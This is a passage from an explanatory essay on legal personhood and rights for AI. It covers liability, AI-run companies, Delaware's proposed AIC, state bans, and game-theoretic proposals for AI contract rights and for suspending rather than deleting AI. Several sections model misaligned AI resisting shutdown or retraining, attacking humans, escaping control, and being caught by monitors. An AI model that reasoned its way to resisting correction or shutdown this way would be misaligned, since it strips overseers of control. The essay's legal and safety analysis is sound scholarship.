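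In 2017, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known objection, that electronic persons would shield the people who make and use them from liability. Chesterman applies their point to self-driving cars. If such a car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, and if the car had no assets, she could not collect damages even if she won.

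Brensing replies that this assumes the machine's liability would replace human liability, when it could add to it. A legislature could make both the car and the manufacturer liable. But the pedestrian would then sue the manufacturer, and it would hardly matter to her whether the car was a legal person. Electronic personhood therefore seems either harmful or unnecessary when there is a solvent manufacturer.

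### A company with no human member

Software might not need a new legal status if it could control an ordinary company. In 2016 the American law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to do this with a limited liability company (LLC), a common business form whose owners are called members. The members can write most of the company's rules themselves, in a contract called the operating agreement. Bayern's method has four steps:

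1. A human founder files the paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The agreement provides that the company will continue even if it has no members.
4. The founder withdraws.

If this works, the program makes the company's decisions. The program is not a legal person, but the company remains one and can own the servers the program runs on, hire staff and sue people.

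The first step is uncontroversial if a human takes it. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a state commission that an AI probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, according to GovTech. The second step is more doubtful because statutes often require a company's manager to be a "person", which a program is not. Bayern's method avoids this problem by giving the program no office. Instead, the company has a contractual duty to follow the program's output, much as a fund might have a duty to follow a share index. But once the founder has gone, a court might find that nobody has authority to sign documents for the company or to replace a faulty program.

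The last two steps are the most disputed. Under a model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern treats this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. A judge could reply that no legislature meant to allow companies without owners. Some states also word the rule differently. The founder might instead form two LLCs and make each the only member of the other, so that neither has a human member. A judge who objected to the first arrangement would probably object to this one too.

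The law professor Lynn LoPucki called for legislation against this possibility because he feared that such "algorithmic entities" would help people evade responsibility and commit crimes. Brensing thinks that laws requiring companies to disclose their human owners have partly dealt with this, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the federal disclosure rule.

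Some states also recognise businesses governed by software on a blockchain. ECGI's *Personhood for AI coming to a jurisdiction near you* notes that most of these run on very passive programs, unlike an AI that makes its own plans. These businesses are a precedent for putting software in charge of a company, but weak evidence of what would happen if the software were intelligent.

### Gervais and Nay's "interspecific" law

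Gervais, who had earlier proposed regulating AI through its makers, went further in a 2023 article in *Science* with John Nay, the founder of the legal AI company Norm Ai. They called a legal system that includes AI agents "interspecific", as if a new species had joined it. They wrote that whether AI will ever escape human control was conjecture, but that entities no human directs might soon enter the legal system.

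Gervais and Nay preferred "wrapping" AI in a legal form, such as a company, rather than banning powerful AI. Victims and regulators would then have a defined target for legal action. Developers could also build knowledge of the law into AI agents and train other agents to check compliance.

Nay has since helped turn the idea into a bill. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, repeat the claim that nothing in several states' law clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. They argue that a ban would fail and that the activity would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. This is plausible for small online businesses but weaker for companies that want American customers, staff or bank accounts, since they must deal with American law wherever they are registered. Stan (2026), in *Delaware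 AIC*, points out that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez have a conflict of interest, since one would run the scheme and the other heads the firm building it.

The proposed Delaware bill would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, for a supervised 30-month trial. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) compares the idea with a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna already sets prices and hires employees. At an AIC, the agent would be the legally recognised manager. As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature.

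Unlike Bayern's method, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) requires every AIC to have exactly one member, which in the trial would be another Delaware business. An AIC cannot own another AIC, which rules out the circle of companies that own each other. The member must be technically able to shut the agent down, and if the company loses its agent, the member has to run the business until it appoints a new one. Officials can suspend the trial of any AIC that breaks the law or acts outside its stated purpose.

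The draft also addresses the problem of guilty minds by presuming that an agent knows any fact it holds or can work out, and that it intends whatever an ordinarily prudent human would foresee from its acts. The AI agent that sold a damaged van would therefore be presumed to know about the accident report in its file. The presumption about intent would not cover harm that only a superhuman agent could have foreseen, which is the kind of harm that would be most worrying in a singularity.

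Argentina's government has proposed something similar. President Javier Milei promoted "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June 2026 (Brakel, *Should AIs be people too?*, 2026), and later that month the Senate was debating a company-law reform that would allow them (Perfil, *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos*, 2026). In September, experts warned that the reform, still a bill, could make the country a "laboratory of artificial impunity" (ABC Color, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, 2026).

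Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, notes that the bill would still require these corporations to have a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. That liability would protect victims very little, however, if the real investors paid someone with no savings to sign as the promoter.

### Thin capital and shared failure

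How well a company-like form protects victims depends largely on how much money its owners stand to lose. In a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when owners and developers would still have reason to take enough care.

Suppose an AI business has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs its victims 100. A precaution costing 2 would cut the chance to 5% and the expected harm from 10 to 5, so society would be better off by 3 if the owner took the precaution.

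An owner with 50 at risk would expect to lose 5 without the precaution and 2.5 with it. The precaution saves 2.5 and costs 2, so the owner takes it. If the owner instead splits the business into ten companies with 5 each, an accident can cost only the 5 in the company that caused it. The expected loss is then 0.5 without the precaution and 0.25 with it. The precaution would save only 0.25 and still cost 2, so the owner does not take it. In this example, the owner takes the precaution only if more than 40 is at risk.

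Owners of ordinary businesses can do this too, but each new company usually needs staff, premises or at least some management. An AI company needs almost none of these, so Zucca concludes that requiring a minimum amount of capital for each company becomes ineffective. If the minimum is 5, the owner can form more companies with 5 each.

The Delaware draft might prevent this, perhaps by accident. The member must keep the AIC "adequately capitalized", meaning that its assets must exceed its debts by a minimum amount, and creditors can enforce this duty. On a literal reading, an AIC that had assets of 5 and owed a victim 100 would no longer be adequately capitalised, and its member would have to make up the difference. But another clause protects the member if the company had enough capital when it caused the harm, and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the member as generally shielded from the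 AIC's debts. Judges would have to reconcile the two clauses. Even if they chose the reading that favours victims, it would help only if the member had money, and the member may itself be a limited liability company.

Zucca also worries that one defect could make many AI companies fail together, because they run on the same model. If 1,000 companies each have a 10% chance of causing an accident costing 100, and the accidents are independent, there will be about 100 accidents and almost never more than 130. A pooled insurance fund of 15,000 would cover them. If instead a shared defect has a 10% chance of causing all 1,000 accidents at once, the average number of accidents is the same, but when they happen they cost 100,000 and the fund can pay only 15% of that.

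In that case the model's developer is best placed to prevent the harm. Zucca writes that under current rules developers bear only a small fraction of the harm caused by defects in their models. He compares them to banks that sell packages of loans and leave others with the losses if the borrowers default. Regulators have made issuers of these packages keep at least 5% of the risk. Zucca calculates that AI developers would need to keep nearly all the loss that the companies using their models cannot pay. If nobody can observe how much safety work a developer does, the developer would have to bear the full harm.

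Ordinary capital rules may not reward a developer for making a rare disaster less likely. European insurers must hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving the next year. Suppose an AI developer faced the same rule, and its model had a 0.4% chance each year of failing everywhere at once. That is already below the 0.5% chance of ruin the rule allows, so halving it to 0.2% might not reduce the capital the developer had to hold.

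Zucca does not rule out limited liability for AI, but he would count all the companies under one owner's control together, make developers liable for defects in their models, and require them to hold capital to pay for the harm. He would judge capital rules by how much care they encourage as well as by whether companies stay solvent. These seem the right conditions for any company-like form, but they also remove most of the protection that would make the form attractive to owners and developers.

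### Brensing's case for personhood as a precaution

Brensing starts from much the same dilemma as Schwitzgebel but gives a different reason to act. Wrongly granting an AI legal standing would leave contracts that are costly to undo, but he considers wrongly denying it much worse, partly because excluded AI systems might turn against humans. He therefore invokes the precautionary principle, under which governments may act against a serious harm before scientists are certain of it.

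Brensing's solution uses two ordinary companies. An AI runs the operating company, which signs contracts and owns assets. A human-controlled holding company owns the operating company, carries ultimate liability and can veto the AI's decisions or shut it down. The operating company must keep secure records, publish quarterly reports and pass yearly audits. Breaking criminal law would suspend the AI's control immediately. Brensing is developing a pilot in Cyprus.

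The design keeps a human in control of the AI, but it does little to prevent the mistake that is supposed to justify it, which is failing to protect an AI that might be conscious. The company is the legal person, and the AI's human controller may still switch it off. If the AI could suffer, it would be no better protected than before. The case for making AI decisions easier to trace is stronger, and it doesn't depend on whether AI might be conscious.

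Brensing also says the structure makes humans more accountable, since a victim could sue the operating company and then pursue the holding company. But both companies have limited liability, so to reach the human's own money the victim would have to persuade a court to "pierce the corporate veil". Judges generally do this only when somebody has abused the company form. Zucca's owner who has 5 at risk could adopt this structure without taking any more care.

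The AI's operating company would spend half of its profits on research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including advocacy for the possible legal recognition of artificial entities. It would keep the other half, partly to expand its capabilities.

### Machine corporations and the loss of control

Hoel and Aguirre fear this kind of progression. An AI that ran a company would exercise all the person-like rights that companies already have. For example, Hoel writes in his own summary that American companies can give money to political campaign groups, so AI-run companies could too, including to groups that support more rights for AI. He also argues that rights are by nature freedom from control, so giving them to AI means losing some control over it.

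That last claim is too broad. Under the Delaware draft, the rights belong to the company, and its member can alter or retrain the agent that manages it, so the agent gains little freedom from control. An AIC may act only within its stated purpose, so a company set up to sell shoes probably could not fund a candidate for governor.

The objection is much stronger against Bayern's company. Because it has no member, nobody has the legal power to retrain the program or take the money away, and property law would protect the company's servers against everyone else. Between these extremes, an owner could keep the legal power to intervene but never use it. If a superhuman agent earned large profits and explained its decisions persuasively, its owner might approve whatever it proposed. The one required member would then resemble Solum's human trustee, who mostly signed papers.

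Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons keep control of AI systems. They also recommend registering AI systems and making their decisions readable in court, so that nobody could use the systems to avoid liability. Companies could still use AI for nearly all their work under these measures, provided that a human remains responsible for it.

### States that bar AI personhood

At least four American states had explicitly prohibited AI personhood by November 2026, according to Hoel and Aguirre. Idaho did so in 2022, in a statute that also denies personhood to animals, the environment and inanimate objects. North Dakota followed in 2023 by excluding AI from its legal definition of "person". A 2024 Utah statute forbids government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI and for a list of other things, including land, plants and astronomical objects.

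*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the *California Law Review*, explains these laws using legislative records and conversations with state representatives. Legislators denied AI personhood because it is not genetically human. The article objects that companies are not genetically human either, yet the same states have always treated them as persons.

This inconsistency leaves a large gap in the bans. A company run by AI is still a company, and the Idaho statute does not prevent companies from being persons or dictate how they make decisions. North Dakota's definition of "person" still includes organisations. It might stop an AI from holding an office that only a "person" can hold, but Bayern's program holds no office. Utah's statute is harder to assess because it forbids recognising AI personhood as well as granting it. Suppose a Delaware AIC sued a customer in Utah. The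 customer could argue that recognising the AIC would amount to recognising AI personhood. The AIC would probably win by replying that it was a company with an owner, like any other.

The Delaware draft gives opponents one good argument, because it defines "person" to include an AI agent when the word refers to a manager, and it binds the agent itself to the operating agreement. Anyone who thinks a single legal duty is enough for personhood would have to call the agent a legal person. A Utah court could refuse to recognise the agent on that basis and still recognise the company.

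Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, targeted the company route more directly. Besides denying AI legal personhood, it would prevent an AI from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. The bill would block an Ohio version of the AIC, but it might not stop a Delaware AIC from operating in Ohio, because American courts normally let the state where a company was formed decide who may manage it. It also would not stop a human manager from approving everything an AI suggested.

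The bans mostly prevent judges from declaring an AI system a person. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor's *AI as Legal Persons* concludes that courts are unlikely to do that anyway without legislation. The company route is more likely to succeed because it requires only a filing or a change to business law. Federal politicians have begun to notice this route. James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan in October 2026, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

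### Other ways to pay the victim

Legislators could close the responsibility gap without creating a new legal person. Ehrett would apply ordinary product liability where AI is a tool that people administer and, where it acts more independently, would look to cases about animals. Those cases are useful because the keeper of a tiger is typically liable for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful, and courts don't have to decide whether the tiger was to blame. Chesterman recommends making AI decisions traceable, imposing strict duties of oversight and requiring financial security for possible harm.

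The table applies the main options to the accident that costs 100.

| Rule | What the victim can recover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is a legal person with assets of 5 | 5 | The owner has little reason to take care |
| Strict liability for an owner with 50 | 50 | The owner may be poor, or may have vanished |
| Strict liability for a developer with ample assets | 100 | One defect may cause more harm than the developer can pay for |
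| Compulsory insurance up to 100 | 100 | A shared failure may bankrupt the insurer |
| Registration alone | Whatever the registered owner can pay | It identifies a defendant but provides no money |

Insurance can also encourage care, but only if the insurer can check that the owner has taken it. In the example, a fair premium is 10 without the precaution and 5 with it, so an owner who can prove they took the precaution spends 2 to save 5. If the insurer cannot tell careful owners from careless ones, it has to charge both the same, and taking the precaution no longer lowers the premium. Checking is harder for AI than for a factory sprinkler because the developer may change the model overnight.

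The measures work best together. With registration, a victim would know whom to sue; under strict liability, she would not have to prove fault; and insurance would provide the money. Developer liability would cover defects that affect many companies at once. Personhood would add little to this combination as long as somebody owns the AI. It could help when an AI has money but no owner, since a court could order payment from the AI's own account. But a legislature could achieve the same result by letting victims claim against abandoned property, as admiralty courts have long allowed claims against a ship.

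An escaped AI is the hardest case for all these rules. It would have no insurer, and its former owner might be unable to pay. A legislature could declare it a person and order it to register, but a superhuman AI that had already evaded its owner would have little reason to comply unless it benefited from registering.

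## Contract and property rights for AI as a way to avoid conflict

An escaped AI might deal with a court voluntarily if the law offered it something it wanted. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, base a legal theory on this idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They would let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. They think these rights would give humans and AI a reason not to attack each other. Their argument does not depend on whether AI is conscious or deserves rights for its own sake.

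It concerns AI that can anticipate what people will do and is "misaligned", meaning that it pursues goals people do not want. The AI also has "moderate power", so it has some chance of escaping human control but could not fight humans without risk.

### A game in which both sides strike first

Under current law, a company owns its AI and can switch it off or retrain it. If an AI shares 40% of the company's goals, the company would prefer a replacement that shares 80%. The AI could not achieve its own goals after being replaced, so it has a reason to resist. Its resistance gives the company and the government a stronger reason to stop it. Salib and Goldstein conclude that existing law makes a catastrophic conflict more likely.

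In the 2024 preprint of the article, Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI might attack with computer viruses or biological ones. Each side would try to disable the other permanently, because an opponent that recovered could strike back.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
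|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If the AI expects humans to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If it expects humans to ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for humans. So both attack, and neither could do better by changing only its own choice (a Nash equilibrium). This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side ends up with 1,000 when each could have had 3,000 if both had ignored each other.

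The dilemma depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size. The authors assume that a winner can seize the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that attacking is better than defending. If a surprise attack were worth only 2,500, an AI that expected humans to leave it alone would leave them alone too. They accept that other games might fit the situation, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

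Threatening to punish the AI does not help. It already expects humans to delete it if they can, so a fine or a deletion order adds nothing to what it stands to lose.

### Why a right not to be harmed is not enough

Suppose the law forbade people to delete or retrain an AI needlessly but still let them make it work for them. In Salib and Goldstein's version of the game for this case, humans either exploit the AI or ignore it, and the AI either attacks or obeys. If humans exploit an obedient AI, it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The other payoffs stay the same. The AI now prefers obeying to attacking, which would give it 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting it to ignoring it, which would give them 3,000.

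This seems to prevent a war, though in an odd way. If humans became kinder and left the AI alone, the AI could get 5,000 by attacking them.

It also works only for some payoffs. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to keep exploiting it, so the total to divide must exceed 4,000. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no right of this kind could solve it.

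The more basic problem is that the AI has little reason to believe the promise. Humans have to give something up to protect it, and they might promise protection only to catch it off guard. The promise is even less believable if AI is getting stronger, because people who expect to be weaker later have a reason to attack now. The paper compares this to preventive wars between a leading power and a rising one.

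### How trade is supposed to keep the peace

A peace treaty between humans and AIs would be unenforceable if one side destroyed the other, because no court would remain to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on small contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it likes. Without enforceable contracts, each side would be tempted to take what it was promised and give nothing back. A court can remove that temptation by making the side that cheats pay damages.

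In the model, each side gains 3 from every completed exchange. A surprise attack is still worth 5,000, but it ends the trading for good. After 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001, so if both expect to trade at least that many times, each expects to gain more from peace than from attacking.

The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned. It would also need the right to sue anyone who damaged it, since otherwise people could force it into bargains by threatening it. The paper cites Edward I, who expelled the Jews from England when loans fell due. The paper argues against giving AI every human right, because rights to privacy, unlimited copying and self-improvement would make humans less safe. It makes no firm prediction about the right to vote.

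The figure of 1,667 exchanges leaves out discounting, though people usually value a gain less if they have to wait for it. The paper says that discounting would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but that is true only if both sides are very patient. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one exchange a week, a party that discounted the future by more than about 3% a year would never gain enough from trade to outweigh the gain from a surprise attack. An AI that expected its developer to replace it within months would discount the future far more steeply.

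War remains a possible equilibrium even when the two sides can trade, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, which gets it 1,000 instead of nothing. The paper acknowledges this but expects both sides to choose trade because it is worth so much. If a side gets *T* in total from trade, it should choose trade only if it thinks the chance that the other side will trade is above 1,000/(*T* − 4,000). That threshold is about 99.9% when *T* is 5,001, 50% when *T* is 6,000, and 10% when *T* is 14,000. Two wary sides would therefore risk trade only if it were worth much more than a surprise attack.

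Under this proposal, humans would grant the rights early, while AI is still weak, to build trust. They would be giving up AI work they could have had for free, which would be evidence that they meant to cooperate.

Some evidence suggests that trade reduces conflict among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have had less religious violence. In an experiment, researchers gave randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, and those participants became more likely to vote for peace. But Europe's great powers traded heavily with one another before they went to war in 1914. None of these cases involved a party that could do all of the other's work better and faster, as a superhuman AI might.

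### What a superhuman AI would gain from trade

If an AI wanted only people's resources, it would have no reason to trade once it had bought them. Lasting peace therefore depends on human labour remaining valuable. Salib and Goldstein think it could remain so even if AI became better at every task, because of comparative advantage. Economists use this idea to explain why a country can gain by importing goods it could make more efficiently itself. Whether both sides gain from trade depends on how much of one good each must give up to produce another.

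| | Designs in an hour | Or repairs in an hour | Cost of one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 designs |
| Human | 1 | 2 | Half a design |

Suppose the human and the AI trade one design for one repair. The human spends an hour making two repairs and receives two designs, when she could have made only one herself. The AI would have needed a twenty-fifth of an hour to make those repairs. It can make four designs in that time and gives the human two, so it gains two. Trade has doubled the human's income but made the AI only 2% better off.

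Hiring more people would increase the gain as long as the AI had more repairs for them to do. The paper also argues that trade can become more valuable as AI improves, because the AI's time becomes too valuable to spend on minor tasks. This is true if the AI improves mainly at design. If it could make 1,000 designs an hour but still only 50 repairs, it would gain 38 designs from the same trade. That is only 3.8% of its output, and the share could never exceed 4%, because the human saves it only a twenty-fifth of an hour. If it instead became ten times better at both tasks, it would again gain two designs, or 0.2% of its output.

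A 2% gain gives the AI a reason to trade with the human instead of ignoring her, but it could also take what she has. Suppose the land and electricity she uses could raise its output by 5%. Seizing them would give it five extra designs an hour, compared with two from trade. If the attack meant producing 1,000 fewer designs, the additional three an hour would make up for the loss in about two weeks.

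The risk of losing matters more. Suppose the attack uses no resources up front but the AI would be destroyed if it lost. With a 10% chance of losing, its average output after attacking would be 90% of 105, or 94.5 designs an hour. Trading would give it 102 and leaving the human alone would give it 100, so it would do better not to attack even if it couldn't trade. Trade changes the AI's decision only if its chance of losing is between about 2.9% and 4.8%. Above that range it would leave the human alone even without trade, and below it the AI would attack even if it could trade.

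The paper also emphasises the cost of war. In one of its examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each can therefore expect 40% from fighting, and both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than that. But suppose the AI has a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2%. The AI can then expect 93.1% from fighting and humans can expect 4.9%. A peaceful bargain is still possible, but humans would get less than 7%. Such a bargain depends on the mutual vulnerability that Hart described, and as one side's vulnerability disappears, the other side loses most of its share.

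Salib and Goldstein concede that comparative advantage could fail. An AI short of energy would not want to use any to keep people alive, since it could do their work with less. It would then have an incentive to seize the power supply and let them starve. A shortage of chips would be safer for people, because they do not need advanced AI chips to live. Salib and Goldstein also accept that rights would not restrain an AI that needed nothing from humans and could defeat them with almost no loss to itself. If the first candidate for rights were that powerful, they write, humans would die whether or not it received them.

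Rights could also make the danger worse. An AI might trade peacefully for years, spend its earnings on chips or weapons, and attack once it was strong enough. The proposal would therefore forbid an AI to improve itself without human oversight or to buy weapons or political influence, and might require it to record how it used its computing power. An AI with property would have something to lose if it broke these rules. Penalties would have to reflect how much closer a breach brought the AI to being uncontrollable, even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

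The authors also suggest that humans keep some means of hurting a hostile AI. An off-switch that worked only some of the time would make an attack riskier for the AI. So would a system that crippled the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover, since losing the chips would probably hurt the AI more than it would hurt people. In the example above, such measures would do more for peace than the two designs' gains from trade. Rights would still help, because a threat works better on an AI that can expect a good life, by its own standards, if it behaves.

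The argument that contract and property rights for AI would make people more prosperous is stronger than the argument that they would keep the peace. The human in the example doubles her income, and the authors expect that AI might pay people well to maintain its computers and might supply valuable scientific discoveries in return. People would also keep hiring one another for jobs that weren't worth AI's time. But the price of a repair could be anywhere between half a design and two designs. If many people competed for the work, the price might fall close to half a design, and the AI would get almost all the gain. The authors also worry that people might not retrain fast enough if AI overtook them at one job after another within a few years.

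### Who would enforce the contracts

While AI has only moderate power, ordinary courts might be able to enforce contracts between humans and AIs. If an AI failed to deliver a vaccine, a judge could order payment from its account. If a human cheated an AI, the judge would have to enforce the AI's claim against a fellow human, and legislators who disliked the result could tax away what the AI earned.

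Salib and Goldstein reply that states enforce the contracts of foreign companies, which cannot vote, and rarely tax them so heavily that their rights become worthless, because a state that did so would lose the benefits of trade. This is a good answer as long as the state wants the trade more than the AI's property. But a foreign company usually has a government that can complain or retaliate on its behalf, and an AI might have none.

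Courts cannot force an AI stronger than the state to keep its contracts. Some proponents of AI contract rights admit that neither side can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the courts. Such an AI would therefore obey a judgment only if it valued future trade more than what it could gain by defying the court. Contract law can keep small disputes from ruining a profitable relationship, but only if both sides already gain enough from trade to want to preserve it.

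The model also treats humanity and AI as single players. In practice, a developer would lose the unpaid work of its AI, while everyone would share the benefit of peace, so developers might oppose the rights even if humanity as a whole would gain from them. Similarly, even if a thousand AI systems preferred trade, one with unusual goals might still attack.

### Would rights outlaw an off-switch?

The most common safety objection is that an AI with rights could use them to stop people from switching it off. Alexander and Simon note that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark have all recently raised it. Schwitzgebel, who defends AI rights, shares some of their concern. According to *Debatable AI Persons*, even partial legal protections would hamper efforts to shut down, test, confine or modify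 an AI.

In October 2026 Alexander and Simon replied that the law could require an off-switch even for an AI that it recognised as a natural person. They see no difficulty in giving an AI rights like a company's, because a state can dissolve a company. But a program may keep running after a court has dissolved the company it manages. Salib and Goldstein would also let an AI sue people who damaged it, so legislators would have to specify who could still shut it down and when.

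The two authors assume that an AI that is a natural person would have a right to "continuity of existence", similar to the human right to life. Deleting the AI would infringe this right, but suspending it would not, provided that somebody preserved its weights (the numbers set by training) and a record of its current state. A suspended AI would lose only its liberty, and unlike a prisoner it would not age or suffer. Governments already restrict people's liberty to protect the public, for example by quarantining them during an epidemic. Storage seems affordable, since Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists.

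When rights conflict, many courts ask whether a restriction has a legitimate aim and whether a milder one would be enough. If suspending an AI would protect people, deleting it would be unnecessary. Due process determines how officials must reach the decision. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court told judges to weigh the interest at stake for the individual, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest. A reversible suspension costs the AI relatively little and might prevent a catastrophe, so it would be reasonable to suspend first and hold the hearing afterwards. Alexander and Simon propose roughly this procedure:

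1. A monitoring AI, which is not itself a legal person, finds signs of danger and suspends the suspect immediately.
2. A board of humans and AI persons reviews the evidence, and an agent whom the suspect chose in advance speaks for it.
3. The board restarts the AI or keeps it suspended, subject to appeal and regular review. The government may have to justify each extension.

They also expect these guarantees to make AI less likely to resist. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of resisting successfully and humans will delete it if it fails. If they will also delete it when it complies, it should resist. If they will instead suspend it when it complies, with an 80% chance of restarting it, it should comply. But an AI with a 90% chance of resisting successfully should resist in both cases, so the guarantee works best on AI that humans could probably overpower anyway.

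Salib and Goldstein's argument against negative rights applies here too. A suspended AI has nothing to offer and cannot threaten anyone, and restarting it would be risky, so it might reasonably doubt that humans would keep their promise to restart it. Alexander and Simon think that only rights a government cannot withdraw may be strong enough to secure cooperation when an AI's existence is at stake. Independent reviews would make the promise more believable, but the AI would still rely on humans to respect them.

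Several cases remain open. The two authors accept that a suspension that never ends amounts to deletion. If nobody found a way to make the AI safe, a government would have to infringe its right to exist or release it while it was still dangerous. Compulsory retraining might avoid this choice, but if it changed the AI's values deeply enough, the retrained system might be a different person. An AI might also claim a right to privacy against researchers who wanted to inspect its internal workings, a question the authors leave for later work.

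They expect the use of predictions to be the most controversial part of their proposal. Suppose one AI in 1,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches 99% of the dangerous ones but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. About ten of every eleven AI systems it suspended would be harmless. That may be acceptable for a suspension of a few days, but much less so for one of many years. After a serious crime, a court might consider deletion as a punishment, which they would treat as a death penalty, and many countries prohibit the death penalty. They have not settled whether deletion would be a permissible punishment if an AI failed to report its own dangerous tendencies before they led to harm.

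Their proposal also assumes that officials can tell which system they are suspending. Alexander and Simon would require a legal person to have a lasting identity, and they doubt that today's language models have one, since many copies of a model can run at once. They also suggest that an AI that could never be made to act morally would probably not qualify as a person. The law would then not prevent anyone from switching it off, but they expect it would resist.

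## How lawmakers can choose when the probabilities are unknown

Nobody knows what fraction of AI systems are dangerous, or how likely superhuman AI is to cause a catastrophe. If a lawmaker knew that, say, one system in 1,000 was dangerous, she could work out whether a monitor that suspends suspected systems was worth having. Lawmakers have to choose even without such figures, because leaving the law unchanged is also a choice.

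### Risk, uncertainty and gaps in the list

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A roulette player faces *risk*, because she knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, people can list the outcomes but cannot say how likely they are. John Maynard Keynes wrote that "we simply do not know" about matters such as a future European war or the price of copper in twenty years.

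*Radical uncertainty* is a broader term for situations in which nobody can confidently state the possible outcomes or their probabilities. Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales Compagnucci (2018), in *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence*, expect uncertainty to grow as the singularity approaches. They argue that any list of a new technology's effects will be incomplete, partly because people no longer fully understand the systems they build.

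People often have partial knowledge of a probability. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the American law professor Cass Sunstein (2024) calls uncertainty "bounded" when people know, for example, that a probability lies between 1% and 5% but not where in that range.

Superhuman AI raises questions of all these kinds. How many chips a company will install next year is close to a question of risk. Whether AI will outperform people at nearly all cognitive tasks within ten years is uncertain, perhaps within bounds. What such an AI would do is radically uncertain, because there are no earlier cases to count and, as Vinge argued, people cannot easily foresee what a better mind will do. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI causes horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing.

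Some economists, including Milton Friedman, rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. They argued that people treat every event as if it had a probability, and that their choices reveal that probability. Sunstein replies that one could also calculate probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about strangers and mysterious noises, but it doesn't follow that anyone should act on those probabilities. He does accept that regulators seldom face pure Knightian uncertainty and can usually name at least a range of probabilities.

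### Why experts' estimates do not average out

Suppose one specialist puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 50%. Their ordinary average is about 25%. Their geometric average, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is about 2.2%. Statisticians have defended both methods, so a lawmaker gets two answers that differ by a factor of eleven for reasons unrelated to AI. She could also change either average by inviting a third specialist.

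Averaging a crowd's guesses of an ox's weight works well because many of the errors are independent and cancel out. AI specialists know much the same facts but disagree about which theory explains them, so their errors may not cancel out in the same way. A lawmaker who trusted both specialists equally could reasonably settle on the average of their estimates, 25%. But trusting them equally is itself a judgement about which theory is right, and she consulted them because she could not make that judgement.

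Agreement among experts would not solve the problem either. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons but got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would be inert. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. An average of the designers' forecasts would have contained the same mistake.

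Forecasts about AI have failed too. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, mention a set of hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected to resist AI for at least several years. Earlier models had solved 2% of them, and then OpenAI's o3 solved over 25%. The range of expert opinion gives lawmakers a reason not to assume that the chance of catastrophe is zero, but it doesn't establish what that chance is.

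### Rubin's measures that pay off either way

Edward Rubin (2020), in *Beneficial Precaution*, proposes a way for lawmakers to act without deciding which experts are right. His case is the singularity, which he defines as the point at which machines design, build and operate other machines. Some specialists call this imminent and others call it science fiction, and Rubin thinks technical knowledge has become too specialised for outsiders to judge between them.

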